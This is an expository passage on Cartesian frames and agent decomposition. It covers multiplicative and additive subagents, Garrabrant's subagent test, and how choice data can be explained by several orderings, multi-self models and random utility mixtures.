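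The six columns have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and a subset gives a sub-tensor if Jack and Kate each still face all three of their states. 40 subsets meet this condition. The four smallest have two columns each: the correct pair (2 and 5), the pair in which either Jack or Kate is dictator (3 and 4), and two pairs that combine a correct column with one in which Luke is dictator (2 and 6, or 1 and 5).

### Which details to record

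The sum or product of two frames is the same whether we discard detail from the worlds before or after combining them. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* uses the vote example to show that the order matters for the tensor. Combining the frames and then discarding the ballots gave two columns, while discarding the ballots first gave six.

Adding detail to the worlds affects the two kinds of split differently. It never removes a column from a plain sum, because a sum pairs the parts' states whatever the worlds are called. In a team, both members' frames must agree on the world that results from each joint act, so more detailed worlds leave fewer ways for them to agree. If every world records what each member did and the full state of everything outside the team, the argument about Luke's vote holds in general. The outside state must be the same down every column and across every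 row of the grid, so there is exactly one grid for each outside state, and the members' frames determine the team's.

Recording too much can also be a problem, because extra detail separates acts that the original description treats as the same. For example, if the worlds recorded the planner's whole rule, all eight joint acts of the navigator and the planner would have different rows, and the collapse would not reduce them to four roads.

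The worlds need enough detail to show each member's contribution while we combine the members. To check that the team gives back the original agent, we then reduce the worlds to the level of detail in that agent's description. If we have only the less detailed frames, as with Jack and Kate after we discard the ballots, we can't work out the missing detail from them, so we have to state which columns belong to the team, as we did for sub-sums.

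### Members that cannot form a team

Externalizing always produces two members that fit together, because it starts with the whole agent. If we start with two members instead, they may not fit.

The simplest case is two members who control the same fact, such as two copies of the driver's inland subagent. If the first copy takes the highway and the second takes the country road, the first copy's frame requires the result 5 and the second's requires 6. No world can fill that cell of the grid, so the team has no columns.

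*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* shows that a team's matrix has rows but no columns whenever one member can ensure some set S of worlds and the other can prevent it, meaning the other has an option whose row lies entirely outside S. If both members used those options, the resulting world would have to be both in S and outside it. So no agent with control over anything can form a team with itself. A matrix with rows but no columns collapses to a single option with no states, written ⊤. Overlap was harmless when we split by selection, because only one subagent acted at a time.

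Members can be incompatible even if neither can ensure what the other can prevent. Suppose one player has the button that destroys the Earth, and a second player has a switch. Flipping the switch changes whether the Earth survives, whatever everyone else does.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch up | 0 | 1 |
| Switch down | 1 | 0 |

The second player can't ensure or prevent either result, since both rows contain both numbers. But if the first player presses the button, the result is 0 whichever way the switch points. This contradicts the second player's frame, so the tensor again has no columns.

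If the tensor has no columns, there is no sub-tensor either. A sub-tensor can only select from the tensor's columns, and a team without columns contains no worlds, so we can't get back members whose frames do contain worlds.

A tensor can also have columns and still not give back its members. Suppose the player with the button joins a bystander whose frame has one option, one state and the single entry 0, which guarantees that the Earth will be lost. The only grid that fits has 0 in both cells, so the tensor has one column, and the player gets 0 whether they press or refrain. The player's own frame contains a 1, and deleting columns can't bring it back, so these two have no sub-tensor.

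If the matrix of a proposed team has no columns, the members contradict each other. If it has columns, but one member loses any of its own columns when we move the other into the environment, no selection of columns from the matrix will work. If both members keep all their own columns, the team is possible, but the matrix may include columns that don't belong, like the one in the button game.

### Multiplicative subagents

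A member of a team is a multiplicative subagent of it. It is called multiplicative because each of the team's options is a pair, with one option from each member, so the number of team options is the product of the members' numbers rather than the sum. An additive subagent has fewer options than the whole, but a multiplicative subagent's options are coarser, so the navigator can choose "coast" but not "cliff road". As with additive subagents, there are several equivalent definitions.

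Under the sub-tensor definition, C is a multiplicative subagent of D if D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and some other frame C′. Any such C′ is called a **sister** of C in D, just as a frame that completes an additive subagent is called a brother. In Garrabrant's example, a football player's sister is the rest of the team.

Under the **externalizing definition**, C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that C is equivalent to the frame with options X and states Y × Z, and D is equivalent to the frame with options X × Y and states Z. Both frames take their entries from f. For the navigator, X is the two groups, Y is the planner's four rules and Z is the weather. Her frame and the driver's contain the same 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 results before we delete duplicates, and differ only in whether the planner's rule counts as a choice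 or a circumstance.

The **currying definition** again uses a frame M whose "worlds" are D's options. C is a multiplicative subagent of D if it is equivalent to D°(M) for some M in which every option of D appears at least once. Unlike the M of an additive subagent, this M can have many columns. Swapping the rows and columns in the table of the navigator's choices and the planner's rules gives such an M, because all four roads appear in the table.

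Garrabrant and colleagues show that this relation, like the additive one, is reflexive and transitive. Every agent is a member of itself, since we can add a teammate with nothing to decide. A member of a member is also a member of the whole team, so a goalkeeper in the defence is a multiplicative subagent of the football team.

They also prove that C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when D's environment is a multiplicative subagent of C's environment. In the example, the driver's environment is the weather. The navigator's environment also includes the planner, who is part of the agent in the driver's frame.

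## Testing whether something is a subagent, and of which kind

We know that the navigator and the committed driver are subagents because we made them by cutting up a whole agent. Suppose instead that we start with two matrices, C = (A, E, ·) for a candidate and D = (B, F, ⋆) for the whole. Garrabrant defines a relation C ◁ D, meaning that C's agent is a subagent of D's agent. The relation covers commitments, team members, and some agents that are neither.

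Under the **covering definition**, C ◁ D if for every state e in E there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a state f in F such that h(f) = e. In other words, every column of the candidate must come from a column of the whole through some morphism. Different columns can use different morphisms. For finite frames, this gives a test:

1. List every function g that assigns one of D's options to each of C's options.
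2. For each g, write out the matrix whose row for option a is D's row for g(a).
3. Keep g if every column of this matrix is also a column of C. These are the functions that belong to a morphism.
4. C is a subagent of D if the matrices we kept contain, between them, every column of C.

The test requires more than a morphism, as Ann and Bob's picnics show. Ann's frame is the single row (r, s), and Bob's has the rows (r, r, s, s) and (r, s, r, s), one for each town. If we assign Bob's first town to Ann's only option, we get both of her columns, so Ann is a subagent of Bob. In the other direction, we have to assign Ann's only option to both towns, which gives a matrix with the columns "rain in both towns" and "sun in both towns". Bob's frame contains both columns, so the assignment gives a morphism. But the matrix lacks Bob's other two columns, in which the towns have different weather, so Bob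 is not a subagent of Ann.

Garrabrant explains the difference by proving that there is a morphism from C to D exactly when deleting some columns of C and some rows of D (possibly none) makes the two frames equivalent. For example, Bob's frame becomes equivalent to Ann's if we promise him the same weather in both towns, but a promise about the environment doesn't make him a part of her.

The driver with three roads who is promised sunshine is not an additive subagent of the ordinary driver. Step 3 rejects all 3³ = 27 functions, so this driver is not a subagent of any other kind either.

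### A game that helps decide what the whole does

The **currying definition** shows how the test relates to parts and wholes. Under this definition, C ◁ D if C is equivalent to D°(M) for some frame M whose "worlds" are D's options. The definitions for commitments and team members are the same but add conditions on M. In Garrabrant's reading, C's agent plays a game M, whose outcome is what D's agent does. In *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, the columns of D°(M) are pairs (x, f), where x is a state of M's environment and f is a state of D's environment.

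The test constructs such a game, M. Its rows are C's options, its columns are the functions we kept, and the entry in row a and column g is g(a). Every column of D°(M) is then a column of C, because step 3 rejected any function for which this was false. If C passes step 4, every column of C also appears in D°(M), so the two frames are equivalent. Conversely, if we already have a game, each of its columns is a function from C's options to D's options, and these functions pass the test.

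Garrabrant and colleagues also give a shorter definition that uses ⊥, the agent that chooses which world happens. A morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to fixing one state e of C's environment, since each option a then leads to the world a·e. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is the composition of a morphism from C to D and one from D to ⊥. This definition makes it easy to prove that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

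### Quick checks for each kind

We can often reject a candidate without listing any functions. Every column of a subagent comes from the whole, so a subagent's matrix can't contain a world that is missing from the whole's matrix.

A committed agent keeps the whole's environment but may lose outcomes. After we delete duplicate rows and columns, it can't have more rows or columns than the whole. The navigator has 12 distinct columns and the driver with four roads has 3, so the navigator is not a committed agent.

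A team member must have the same set of outcomes as its team, because moving the teammates' choices into the environment removes no outcomes. A driver who gives up the coast loses outcomes 1 and 7, so she isn't a team member of the driver with three roads.

A candidate can pass this check and still not be a team member. For example, the player whose switch reverses whether the Earth survives, with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), could also have a shield that always saves the Earth, with the row (1, 1). If the player gives up the shield, both outcomes remain possible. But if the player without the shield belonged to a team that could do exactly what the player with the shield can, some joint act of the team would always save the Earth. If the player then moved the switch and the teammate changed nothing, the Earth would always be lost, and the player with the shield has no option that does this.

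For an exact answer, we use the functions we kept. The candidate is a commitment if a single one of them supplies all of C's columns. It is a team member if it passes the general test and every option of D appears as g(a) for some kept function g and some option a.

Some agents are both kinds of subagent. Suppose a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway commits to the seaside road, which leaves the row (1, 5, 7). If someone else chooses between the same two roads, a passenger might get 1, 5 or 7 on the seaside road, or 5 on the highway. After we delete duplicates, the passenger's row is also (1, 5, 7), so we can't tell from the matrix whether this agent made a decision or never had one to make.

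### Every subagent is a member of a committed whole

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a decomposition theorem: C ◁ D exactly when there is an agent D′ such that C is a multiplicative subagent of D′ and D′ is an additive subagent of D. Commitments and team membership therefore account for every subagent.

The proof begins by deleting from D the rows of any options that are never an outcome of the game M. The result, D′, is D after a commitment to the remaining options. The deleted rows were not used to produce C, so C is also equivalent to D′°(M). Every option of D′ is an outcome of M, which is the currying condition for a team member. The converse holds because both kinds of subagent satisfy the general definition and the subagent relation is transitive.

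Garrabrant's example is a group of children who choose between baseball and football. In a smaller version, Alice and Bob can play football together or stay at home. If they play, each attacks or defends, so they have five joint acts, four for playing and one for staying at home. Each world specifies who attacks and what the weather is.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | Both, rain | Both, sun |
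| Only Alice attacks | Alice, rain | Alice, sun |
| Only Bob attacks | Bob, rain | Bob, sun |
| Neither attacks | Nobody, rain | Nobody, sun |
| Stay at home | Home, rain | Home, sun |

We can build this agent from its parts. As a footballer, Alice has two options and 2 × 2 = 4 states, one for each combination of Bob's move and the weather. Bob's frame is similar. The worlds include both moves and everything outside the team, so the tensor has only two columns, rain and sun, and we don't need to delete any. The agent that stays at home has one option and the same two kinds of weather. Its plain sum with the football team has 2 × 2 = 4 columns, and in two of them the weather depends on whether the team plays. The sub-sum that removes those two columns is the agent in the table.

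*Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that both parts of any sub-sum or sub-tensor are subagents of the result. The football team is therefore a subagent of the whole, and Alice is a subagent of the team. By transitivity, Alice is also a subagent of the whole.

The test gives the same answer directly. There are 5² = 25 ways to assign one of the five acts to each of Alice's two options. Only two pass step 3, the one where Bob attacks whatever Alice does and the one where he defends whatever she does. Each gives two of her four columns, one for rain and one for sun, and together they cover all four.

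Neither function alone covers all four columns, so Alice is not a commitment of the whole. Neither produces "stay at home", so she is not a team member of the whole either. She is a subagent only through two steps. First, the whole commits to football, which removes the two outcomes at home. Then Bob's choice moves into Alice's environment, which removes no outcomes.

We can also reverse these steps to recover the whole. Starting from Alice, we add Bob, her sister in the football team, and then the agent that stays at home, the team's brother in the whole. The theorem implies that we can recover the original agent from anything that passes the general test by adding a teammate and then some extra options, with the right columns each time. Either addition may be trivial.

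What kind of subagent Alice is depends on which decisions her frame includes. Suppose either player can keep both at home by refusing to play. Each then has three options, and five of the 3 × 3 = 9 joint acts lead to staying at home. Deleting the duplicates leaves the same five acts as before, but Alice is now a team member of the whole in a single step.

If she promises to play, she is left with "attack" and "defend", the same two options as Alice the footballer. But she has six columns instead of four, because Bob can still keep them at home. She is still a team member of the whole, since the team can do everything it could before her promise. Her own commitment therefore differs from a commitment by the group.

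The committed agent between the two steps only has to exist mathematically, and nobody needs to have actually made the commitment. Garrabrant doesn't claim that the two steps will feel natural in every case.

### Two agents that are subagents of each other

A subagent can be larger than the whole agent. Garrabrant gives an example in which an agent chooses between cake and pie. As a single agent, it has two options, one state and no uncertainty.

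If we treat the agent as a team led by Alice, she can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide, so her frame has three rows and two columns.

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks cake | Cake | Cake |
| Alice picks pie | Pie | Pie |
| Alice delegates | Cake | Pie |

Alice is a team member of the agent with two options, because all 3 × 2 = 6 joint acts of Alice and Bob lead to cake or pie, and deleting duplicate rows leaves one for cake and one for pie. But the agent with two options is also a subagent of Alice. If she commits to not delegating, Bob's preference makes no difference, so her two columns become identical and her frame collapses to a choice between cake and pie.

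Each agent is thus a subagent of the other, although their frames are not equivalent. The part has more options than the whole, because delegating to Bob is a distinct option only while he is outside the agent. Once he is inside, delegating is another way to get cake or pie.

Garrabrant compares Alice's third option to a mixed strategy, which in game theory means leaving a choice to chance. Bob acts like a random bit hidden from the environment. Garrabrant conjectures informally that finite agents are subagents of each other exactly when something like adding and removing mixed strategies turns one into the other. He also gives an infinite example where this is false.

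When team members contradict each other, the result is ⊤, the frame with one option and no states. It has no columns to cover, so it is a subagent of every agent. Passing the general test is therefore very weak evidence when the candidate's environment is empty.

### Is this the right notion of a part?

A reader experienced in category theory, the general study of morphisms, pointed out in a comment that the field already has a notion of a part, called a subobject, which differs from Garrabrant's relation. By the reader's calculation, C is a subobject of D if there is a single morphism (g, h) from C to D in which g sends different options to different options and h reaches every state of C's environment. Every subobject is a subagent, but some subagents are not subobjects.

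If we defined subagents as subobjects in the usual sense, we would exclude most team members. A subobject has a single morphism that reaches every state of C's environment, which is exactly what the test for a commitment requires. Once we delete duplicates, every commitment is also a subobject, because two options with the same image under g would have identical rows. Alice the footballer needs two morphisms to cover her columns, so she would not count as part of her football team.

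In return, the relation would be tidier. ⊤ would no longer be part of every agent, because a typical frame has no morphism from ⊤. The reader also notes that two finite frames that are subobjects of each other are the same apart from labels, which rules out the loop between Alice and the agent with two options.

Garrabrant argues that we should think of components and earlier commitments primarily as one concept, partly because the general definition is simple. The decomposition theorem seems a better argument, because it shows that the general relation adds nothing beyond the two familiar ones in sequence. For splitting agents, excluding most teams would be a serious drawback, even if it made the relation tidier. But we can't use C ◁ D to rank agents by size or power.

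### How readers have checked and used the theory

Garrabrant originally claimed that a sum controls only the sets of worlds that one of its parts controls, where controlling a set means being able both to ensure it and to prevent it. In a comment, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample with two possible worlds, x and y. One agent can ensure x but not y, and another can ensure y but not x, so neither controls which world happens. Their sum can ensure either world by selecting the right agent. Garrabrant deleted the claim and said the error came from a proof he had marked as trivial.

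Another commenter was formalising the theory in higher-order logic, a language in which software can check proofs, and had difficulty because the collection of all frames over W is too large to be a set. Any set of frames can serve as the options of a new frame, so if the collection were a set, it would contain a different frame for each of its own subsets, which is impossible by Cantor's theorem. Restricting the theory to finite frames avoids the problem. Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, since he had mostly imagined finite cases, but that infinite frames might be needed later to represent probabilistic strategies.

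Garrabrant and colleagues propose using the frame theory to study whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, and whether irrational individuals can form a rational one. In one existing approach, a group counts as rational if all its members succeed, and the group has no actions of its own. In the frame theory, the group is a superagent with its own options, so philosophers could apply the same standard of rationality to the group and its members. They also ask how much a superagent suffers when its subagents' values differ from its own.

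It leaves open whether a frame has some set of subagents with desirable closure properties, meaning that combining members of the set always gives another member. Such a set might give us a reason to prefer some splits over others. The test gives no such reason, because it accepts every split that the procedures for selection and teams produce.

In a draft of his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah described the theory as a way to think about agency and warned readers not to expect, for example, a method for finding agents inside a neural network. The test has the same limitation, because we need both matrices before we can check whether one describes a part of the other.

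## Splitting an agent known only by its choices

Often we have neither matrix, only a record of what an agent picked from each menu. Subagents recover such an agent if together they reproduce this record. For each menu, the record may show exactly one pick or several alternatives that the agent accepts. If the agent's picks from the same menu vary from day to day, we can record how often it picks each alternative.

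### Agents that accept several alternatives

Suppose a couple is looking for a car. One partner wants a low price and the other wants comfort. Whatever cars are on offer, they test-drive each partner's favourite. Car x is the cheapest and least comfortable, car z is the most expensive and most comfortable, and car y is in between on both. From best to worst, the partner who wants a low price ranks them x, y, z, and the partner who wants comfort ranks them z, y, x.

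| Cars on offer | Favourite on price | Favourite on comfort | Cars they test-drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | y | x, y |
| y, z | y | z | y, z |
| x, z | x | z | x, z |
| x, y, z | x | z | x, z |

The couple accepts y in every pair, but not when all three cars are on offer. An agent with a single preference relation would accept every alternative that nothing else on the menu beats. The couple accepts both cars in each pair, so no car beats another, and such an agent would accept all three from the full menu. The couple's choices therefore don't fit any single preference relation, but two subagents with ordinary rankings recover them exactly.

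A split of this kind exists only if the agent can consider a menu in stages without affecting the result. Write f(A) for the set of alternatives that the agent accepts from a menu A. In the economist Charles Plott's terminology, the agent's choices are path independent if

f(A ∪ B) = f(f(A) ∪ B) for all menus A and B.

This means the agent can cut A down to the alternatives it accepts before it looks at B. If the couple starts with x and y, they keep both. When z arrives, they drop y and keep x and z, as in the table.

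Aizerman and Malishevski announced the main theorem in *General theory of best variants choice* (1981). Suppose an agent accepts at least one alternative from every menu. Its choices are path independent exactly when there are orderings ≥₁, …, ≥ₘ such that, for every menu A,

f(A) = max(A, ≥₁) ∪ … ∪ max(A, ≥ₘ),

where max(A, ≥ᵢ) is the best alternative in A under ≥ᵢ. Each ordering is a subagent that nominates one alternative, and the whole accepts everything that any subagent nominates. This is a team decomposition, because every subagent contributes to every choice. *Affinely representable lattices, stable matchings, and choice functions* (2020) describes a firm in the same way, as a collection of positions, each with its own preferences over workers. Danilov (2021), in *Choice functions on posets*, extends the theorem to alternatives that already come with a partial order.

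It is easy to see why nominations are path independent. If a subagent's favourite in A ∪ B comes from A, it is also that subagent's favourite in A, so the agent keeps it when cutting A down. The other direction requires us to find the subagents. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) gives a construction, which amounts to this:

1. Start with all the alternatives, and put any one that the agent accepts at the top of an ordering.
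2. Remove it, and put any alternative that the agent accepts from the rest in the next place.
3. Continue until no alternatives remain.
4. Repeat this in every possible way, and collect the orderings.

For the couple, we can start with x or z. After x, they accept both y and z from the remaining pair, which gives the orderings x, y, z and x, z, y. Starting with z gives z, y, x and z, x, y. Collecting the top picks of all four orderings from each set of options gives the table back.

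The agent accepts every alternative that these orderings nominate from a menu. It accepted each alternative from everything that remained at that step, and a path-independent agent still accepts it from any smaller menu that contains it. Danilov and Koshevoy prove in *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* that the orderings also nominate every alternative the agent accepts.

Only two of the couple's four orderings are necessary, because only z, y, x puts y above x, and only x, y, z puts y above z. The other two are optional, so four different collections of subagents recover the same choices. Danilov and Koshevoy use the largest collection, which contains every ordering whose top picks the agent always accepts. This convention makes the answer unique, but we have no evidence that the agent contains all those subagents.

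The couple's record doesn't even show that there are two people. A single buyer who ranks the cars x, z, y and always test-drives the best two would produce the same record, accepting both cars in any pair, and x and z from all three. Danilov and Koshevoy list the rule "take the k best" among their examples of path independence, so by the theorem, an agent with one ranking and a quota can always be split into subagents that nominate one alternative each. In the car example, neither subagent has the buyer's actual ranking.

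We can also split the alternatives instead of the agent. Danilov and Koshevoy show that a single partial order explains any path-independent choices if we replace some alternatives with several clones, and accept an alternative whenever it has at least one clone that nothing on the menu beats. For the couple, suppose y has two clones, one that x beats and one that z beats. The couple then accepts y when the menu contains only one of x and z, but rejects it when the menu contains both, because both clones are beaten.

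*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) collects results on when we need more than one relation. Path independence is equivalent to two conditions. Property α requires an agent that accepts an alternative from a menu to accept it from any smaller menu that contains it. The Outcast condition requires that removing rejected alternatives not change which ones the agent accepts. A third condition, property γ, requires an agent that accepts an alternative from each of two menus to accept it from their union. If a path-independent agent also satisfies γ, a single transitive relation explains its choices, although that relation may leave some alternatives unranked. The couple violates γ, because they accept y from {x, y} and from {y, z}, but not from {x, y, z}.

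### Letting the menu select the subagent

If a path-independent agent picks exactly one alternative from every menu, a single ordering explains its choices, so a team of nominators adds nothing. We need another rule to split an agent whose single picks do not follow one ordering.

Luce and Raiffa (1957) describe a customer who picks chicken when a restaurant offers steak and chicken, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, an agent that picks an option from a menu also picks it from every smaller menu that contains it. A single ordering explains an agent's picks exactly when the picks satisfy this condition.

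*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) lets the menu select the ordering. A set of orderings explains the agent's choices if each choice is the best alternative on its menu under at least one ordering in the set. This is a disjunctive decomposition. The customer has one subagent for menus with frog's legs and another for menus without them. A sensible reason for switching is that a kitchen that serves frog's legs probably also cooks a good steak.

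Without a limit on the number of orderings, this rule explains any choices at all. We can give each alternative a subagent that ranks it first, and explain every pick afterwards by the subagent that liked it best. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of orderings, and prove that n alternatives never require more than n − 1:

1. Choose an alternative b that the agent does not pick from the full menu.
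2. For every other alternative a, create an ordering with a first and b second.
3. If the agent picks some a other than b, the ordering with a first explains it.
4. If the agent picks b, the menu must lack some alternative a. The ordering with that a first then has b as its best available alternative.

Suppose the customer always prefers steak or chicken to frog's legs when only two dishes are on offer. If b is chicken, the construction gives the orderings "steak, chicken, frog's legs" and "frog's legs, chicken, steak". The second subagent picks chicken from the menu of steak and chicken. But it ranks frog's legs first, and the customer never picks them, so this ordering is an odd guess at the customer's motives. An ordering with chicken first would work equally well. The customer's choices don't determine which ordering is right, because the second subagent never has to act when frog's legs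 are available.

With three alternatives, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to pick one alternative from each menu of two or more. Six of them follow a single ordering, and the other 18 each need two orderings.

### Why almost all choices need n − 1 orderings

A choice function assigns each menu one of its options. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than n − 1 orderings tends to zero as n grows.

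Suppose n − 2 or fewer orderings explain an agent's choices. We can assume that each has a different favourite. If two orderings shared a favourite, we could move it to the bottom of one of them. The other would still explain every choice of that favourite. The remaining choices explained by the changed ordering all came from menus without that favourite, so the move wouldn't affect them.

Then at least two alternatives, a and b, are not the favourite of any ordering. We can label them so that at most half of the orderings rank a above b. Let T be the set of favourites of the orderings that rank a above b. On any menu that contains a, b and all of T, each of these orderings ranks its own favourite above a, and every other ordering ranks b above a, so the agent can never pick a.

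That is a severe restriction, because there are at least 2^((n−2)/2) such menus, or 512 with 20 alternatives. If we draw a choice function at random, the probability that it never picks a from these menus is at most (19/20)⁵¹², or about 4 in a trillion. There are fewer than 20² × 2²⁰, or about 419 million, ways to choose a, b and T. Multiplying these two bounds shows that at most 0.2% of choice functions on 20 alternatives need only 18 orderings or fewer.

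The number of orderings is therefore a poor way to compare irregular agents, since almost all of them get the same score. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) makes this criticism, especially for large sets of alternatives. But the same result makes a low number informative. Two orderings allow only two picks from any menu, however long, and random choices would almost never fit such a pattern on every menu. Many models of imperfect rationality also explain only a few choice functions. In a chapter of a PhD thesis, Petralia, Giarlotta and Watson show that the fraction explained by known models goes to zero as the number of alternatives grows.

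Even a low number of orderings can be misleading, because it leaves out how complex the selector is. With 20 alternatives there are more than a million menus, and a selector choosing between two orderings could need a separate instruction for each menu. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the explanation of the dinner appeals to us partly because a simple fact about the menu, whether it includes frog's legs, decides which ordering applies.

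### Counting subagents can hide a simpler rule

Some agents follow a short rule that requires many orderings. For example, people often choose the second-cheapest wine. Kalai and colleagues prove that always taking the second-best of n alternatives requires log₂ n orderings, rounded up.

For four wines numbered from the cheapest, their construction gives the orderings 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2. From wines 1, 2 and 4, the drinker takes 2, which is highest in the first ordering. From wines 1, 3 and 4, the drinker takes 3, which is highest in the second. These two orderings explain the choice from every menu, but neither resembles a reason for choosing wine. A better explanation is that the drinker wants to spend little but suspects that the cheapest bottle is undrinkable. We can infer that from the choices only if we know that the alternatives are wines.

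A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale needs far more orderings. Kalai and colleagues show that, if only menus with an odd number of candidates count, a voter facing n candidates in total needs between n − 6√n and n − √n + 1 orderings. With 10,000 candidates, that is between 9,400 and 9,901. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed subagents who seek a balance in every choice would explain the median voter better than thousands who take turns.

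Conversely, a description can mention two motives when one ordering is enough. Suppose someone takes the most moral option if it is moral enough, and otherwise does whatever is best for themselves. Their choices fit a single ordering that puts the sufficiently moral options first, from most to least moral, and then the others in order of self-interest.

A small change to the rule requires a second ordering. Suppose the person takes the most moral option unless it would cost them too much, in which case they do whatever is best for themselves. If they can give away half their savings or nothing, they give half. If they can also give away everything, the most moral option costs too much, so they do what is best for themselves and give nothing. Adding an option they don't take has changed which of the other two they pick.

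### Selves that decide together

Economists also study models in which several selves choose jointly from each menu. Each self has a utility function, and an aggregation rule combines their utilities in a way that can depend on the menu.

For example, we can explain the customer's dinner with a self that cares about price and a self that cares about taste.

| | Price self | Taste self |
|---|---|---|
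| Steak | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 2 | 0 |
| Frog's legs | 1 | −4 |

Suppose the customer weights each self by the gap between its ratings of the best and worst dishes on the menu, and picks the dish with the highest weighted total. With steak and chicken on offer, the weights are 2 for price and 1 for taste. Steak scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 and chicken scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. Adding frog's legs to the menu raises the weight on taste to 5, because the taste self hates them. Steak then scores 5, chicken still scores 4, and frog's legs score 2 × 1 + 5 × (−4) = −18. The customer switches to steak without a selector, although neither self has changed its ratings.

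The dinner thus has both a disjunctive and a team decomposition. Knowing how the selves combine would rule out one of these decompositions. But Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a fully specified aggregation rule typically has no testable implications unless we limit the number of selves, because we can match whatever the agent did by adding more.

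Their result depends on a linear relationship between the number of selves and the choices they can explain. An earlier version of the paper, Ambrus and Rozen's *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), measures how irrational an agent's choices are by counting "mistakes". If the aggregation rule is scale-invariant, which roughly means that changing the units of utility doesn't change the choice, at most five selves per mistake are generically enough to explain the choices. So anyone who explains behaviour by selves in conflict needs independent evidence of how many there are. That evidence is much easier to get for a household, whose members can be counted, than for the selves in one person.

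### Choice frequencies

Now suppose the agent's picks from the same menu vary. In the random utility model, the agent draws one ordering at random each time, with fixed probabilities, and picks the best alternative on the menu under that ordering. We can think of the orderings as one person's changing moods or as different people in a population. Either way, the model is a disjunctive decomposition in which chance selects the subagent. We'll call the probabilities of the orderings a mixture.

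The selector must use the same probabilities for every menu. If the probabilities could vary with the menu, the model would again fit any choices, so it could not be tested.

Let P_A(x) be the frequency with which the agent picks x from menu A. Under a mixture, P_A(x) is the total probability of the orderings that put x above everything else in A. Adding an alternative to a menu therefore can't raise the frequency of any alternative already on it. This condition is called regularity, and a population of Luce and Raiffa's customers would violate it. If 40% picked steak over chicken, but 50% picked steak once frog's legs were available, no mixture could explain their choices.

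Suppose an agent first finds the acceptable alternatives and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* proves that the agent's choice frequencies are regular only if the acceptable sets are path independent, though path independence is not always enough.

With four or more alternatives, regular frequencies may still not come from any mixture. Suppose that a wins half the time in a choice between a and b. Adding c alone leaves a's share at one half, and so does adding d alone, but adding both reduces it to one quarter. We can complete this record without violating regularity:

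| Menu | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Any pair | 1/2 each |
| a, b, c | a 1/2, b 1/4, c 1/4 |
| a, b, d | a 1/2, b 1/4, d 1/4 |
| a, c, d | 1/3 each |
| b, c, d | 1/3 each |
| a, b, c, d | 1/4 each |

No mixture gives these frequencies. Since adding c doesn't reduce how often a is chosen, no ordering with positive probability puts c above a and a above b. The same is true of d. So adding both c and d shouldn't reduce how often a is chosen either.

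The Block–Marschak polynomials detect such contradictions. For each menu A and each x in A,

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| P_B(x),

where the sum runs over all menus B that contain A, and |B∖A| is the number of alternatives in B but not in A. In the example,

q(a, {a, b}) = 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4.

If a mixture of orderings produced the frequencies, q(x, A) would be the probability of drawing an ordering that ranks everything outside A above x, and x above the rest of A, so it couldn't be negative. Conversely, if every Block–Marschak polynomial is at least zero, some mixture of orderings produces the frequencies (Falmagne's theorem, 1978).

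With three alternatives, the polynomials also give the mixture. The value q(x, {x, y}) = P_{x,y}(x) − P_{x,y,z}(x) is the probability of the ordering z, x, y. For example, if steak is chosen over chicken 70% of the time, but only 50% of the time when fish is also available, the ordering "fish, steak, chicken" has a probability of 20%. There are six such values, one for each ordering, so the choice frequencies determine the mixture.

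The test is hard to apply in practice because it requires frequencies from every menu, and ten alternatives already have 1,023 menus. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) notes that researchers know little about how to characterize the model when some frequencies are missing. The paper provides an algorithm that finds the tightest bounds on the missing frequencies if the available data are consistent with the model.

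Real frequencies also come from limited samples, so a slightly negative polynomial could be due to chance. Kitamura and Stoye (2018) proposed a statistical test that allows for this, but it requires too much computation in many applications. Turansick (2025), in *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models*, attributes much of this computation to describing the permitted frequencies by their corners instead of their faces, and proposes an equivalent test. The description by faces can be much shorter. With ten alternatives there are 3,628,800 orderings, each giving a corner, but only 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 Block–Marschak inequalities.

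### Different mixtures with the same frequencies

Even perfect data on choices from every menu may not determine the subagents. Fishburn (1998) gives an example with four alternatives, a, b, c and d. One agent draws the ranking abcd or badc, each with probability 1/2. Another draws abdc or bacd, also with probability 1/2 each. The two agents choose each alternative with the same probability from every menu.

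| Menu | abcd or badc | abdc or bacd |
|---|---|---|
| Contains both a and b | a 1/2, b 1/2 | a 1/2, b 1/2 |
| Contains a but not b | a always | a always |
| Contains b but not a | b always | b always |
| Only c and d | c 1/2, d 1/2 | c 1/2, d 1/2 |

The two agents have no subagent in common, but they choose each option with the same frequency from every menu. They differ in which preferences go together. In the first agent, any subagent that prefers apples to bananas also prefers cherries to dragonfruit, while in the second it prefers dragonfruit to cherries. No single choice reveals both preferences, because neither agent ever picks cherries or dragonfruit when apples or bananas are available. Any blend of the two mixtures also gives the same frequencies, so infinitely many mixtures of subagents reproduce these choices.

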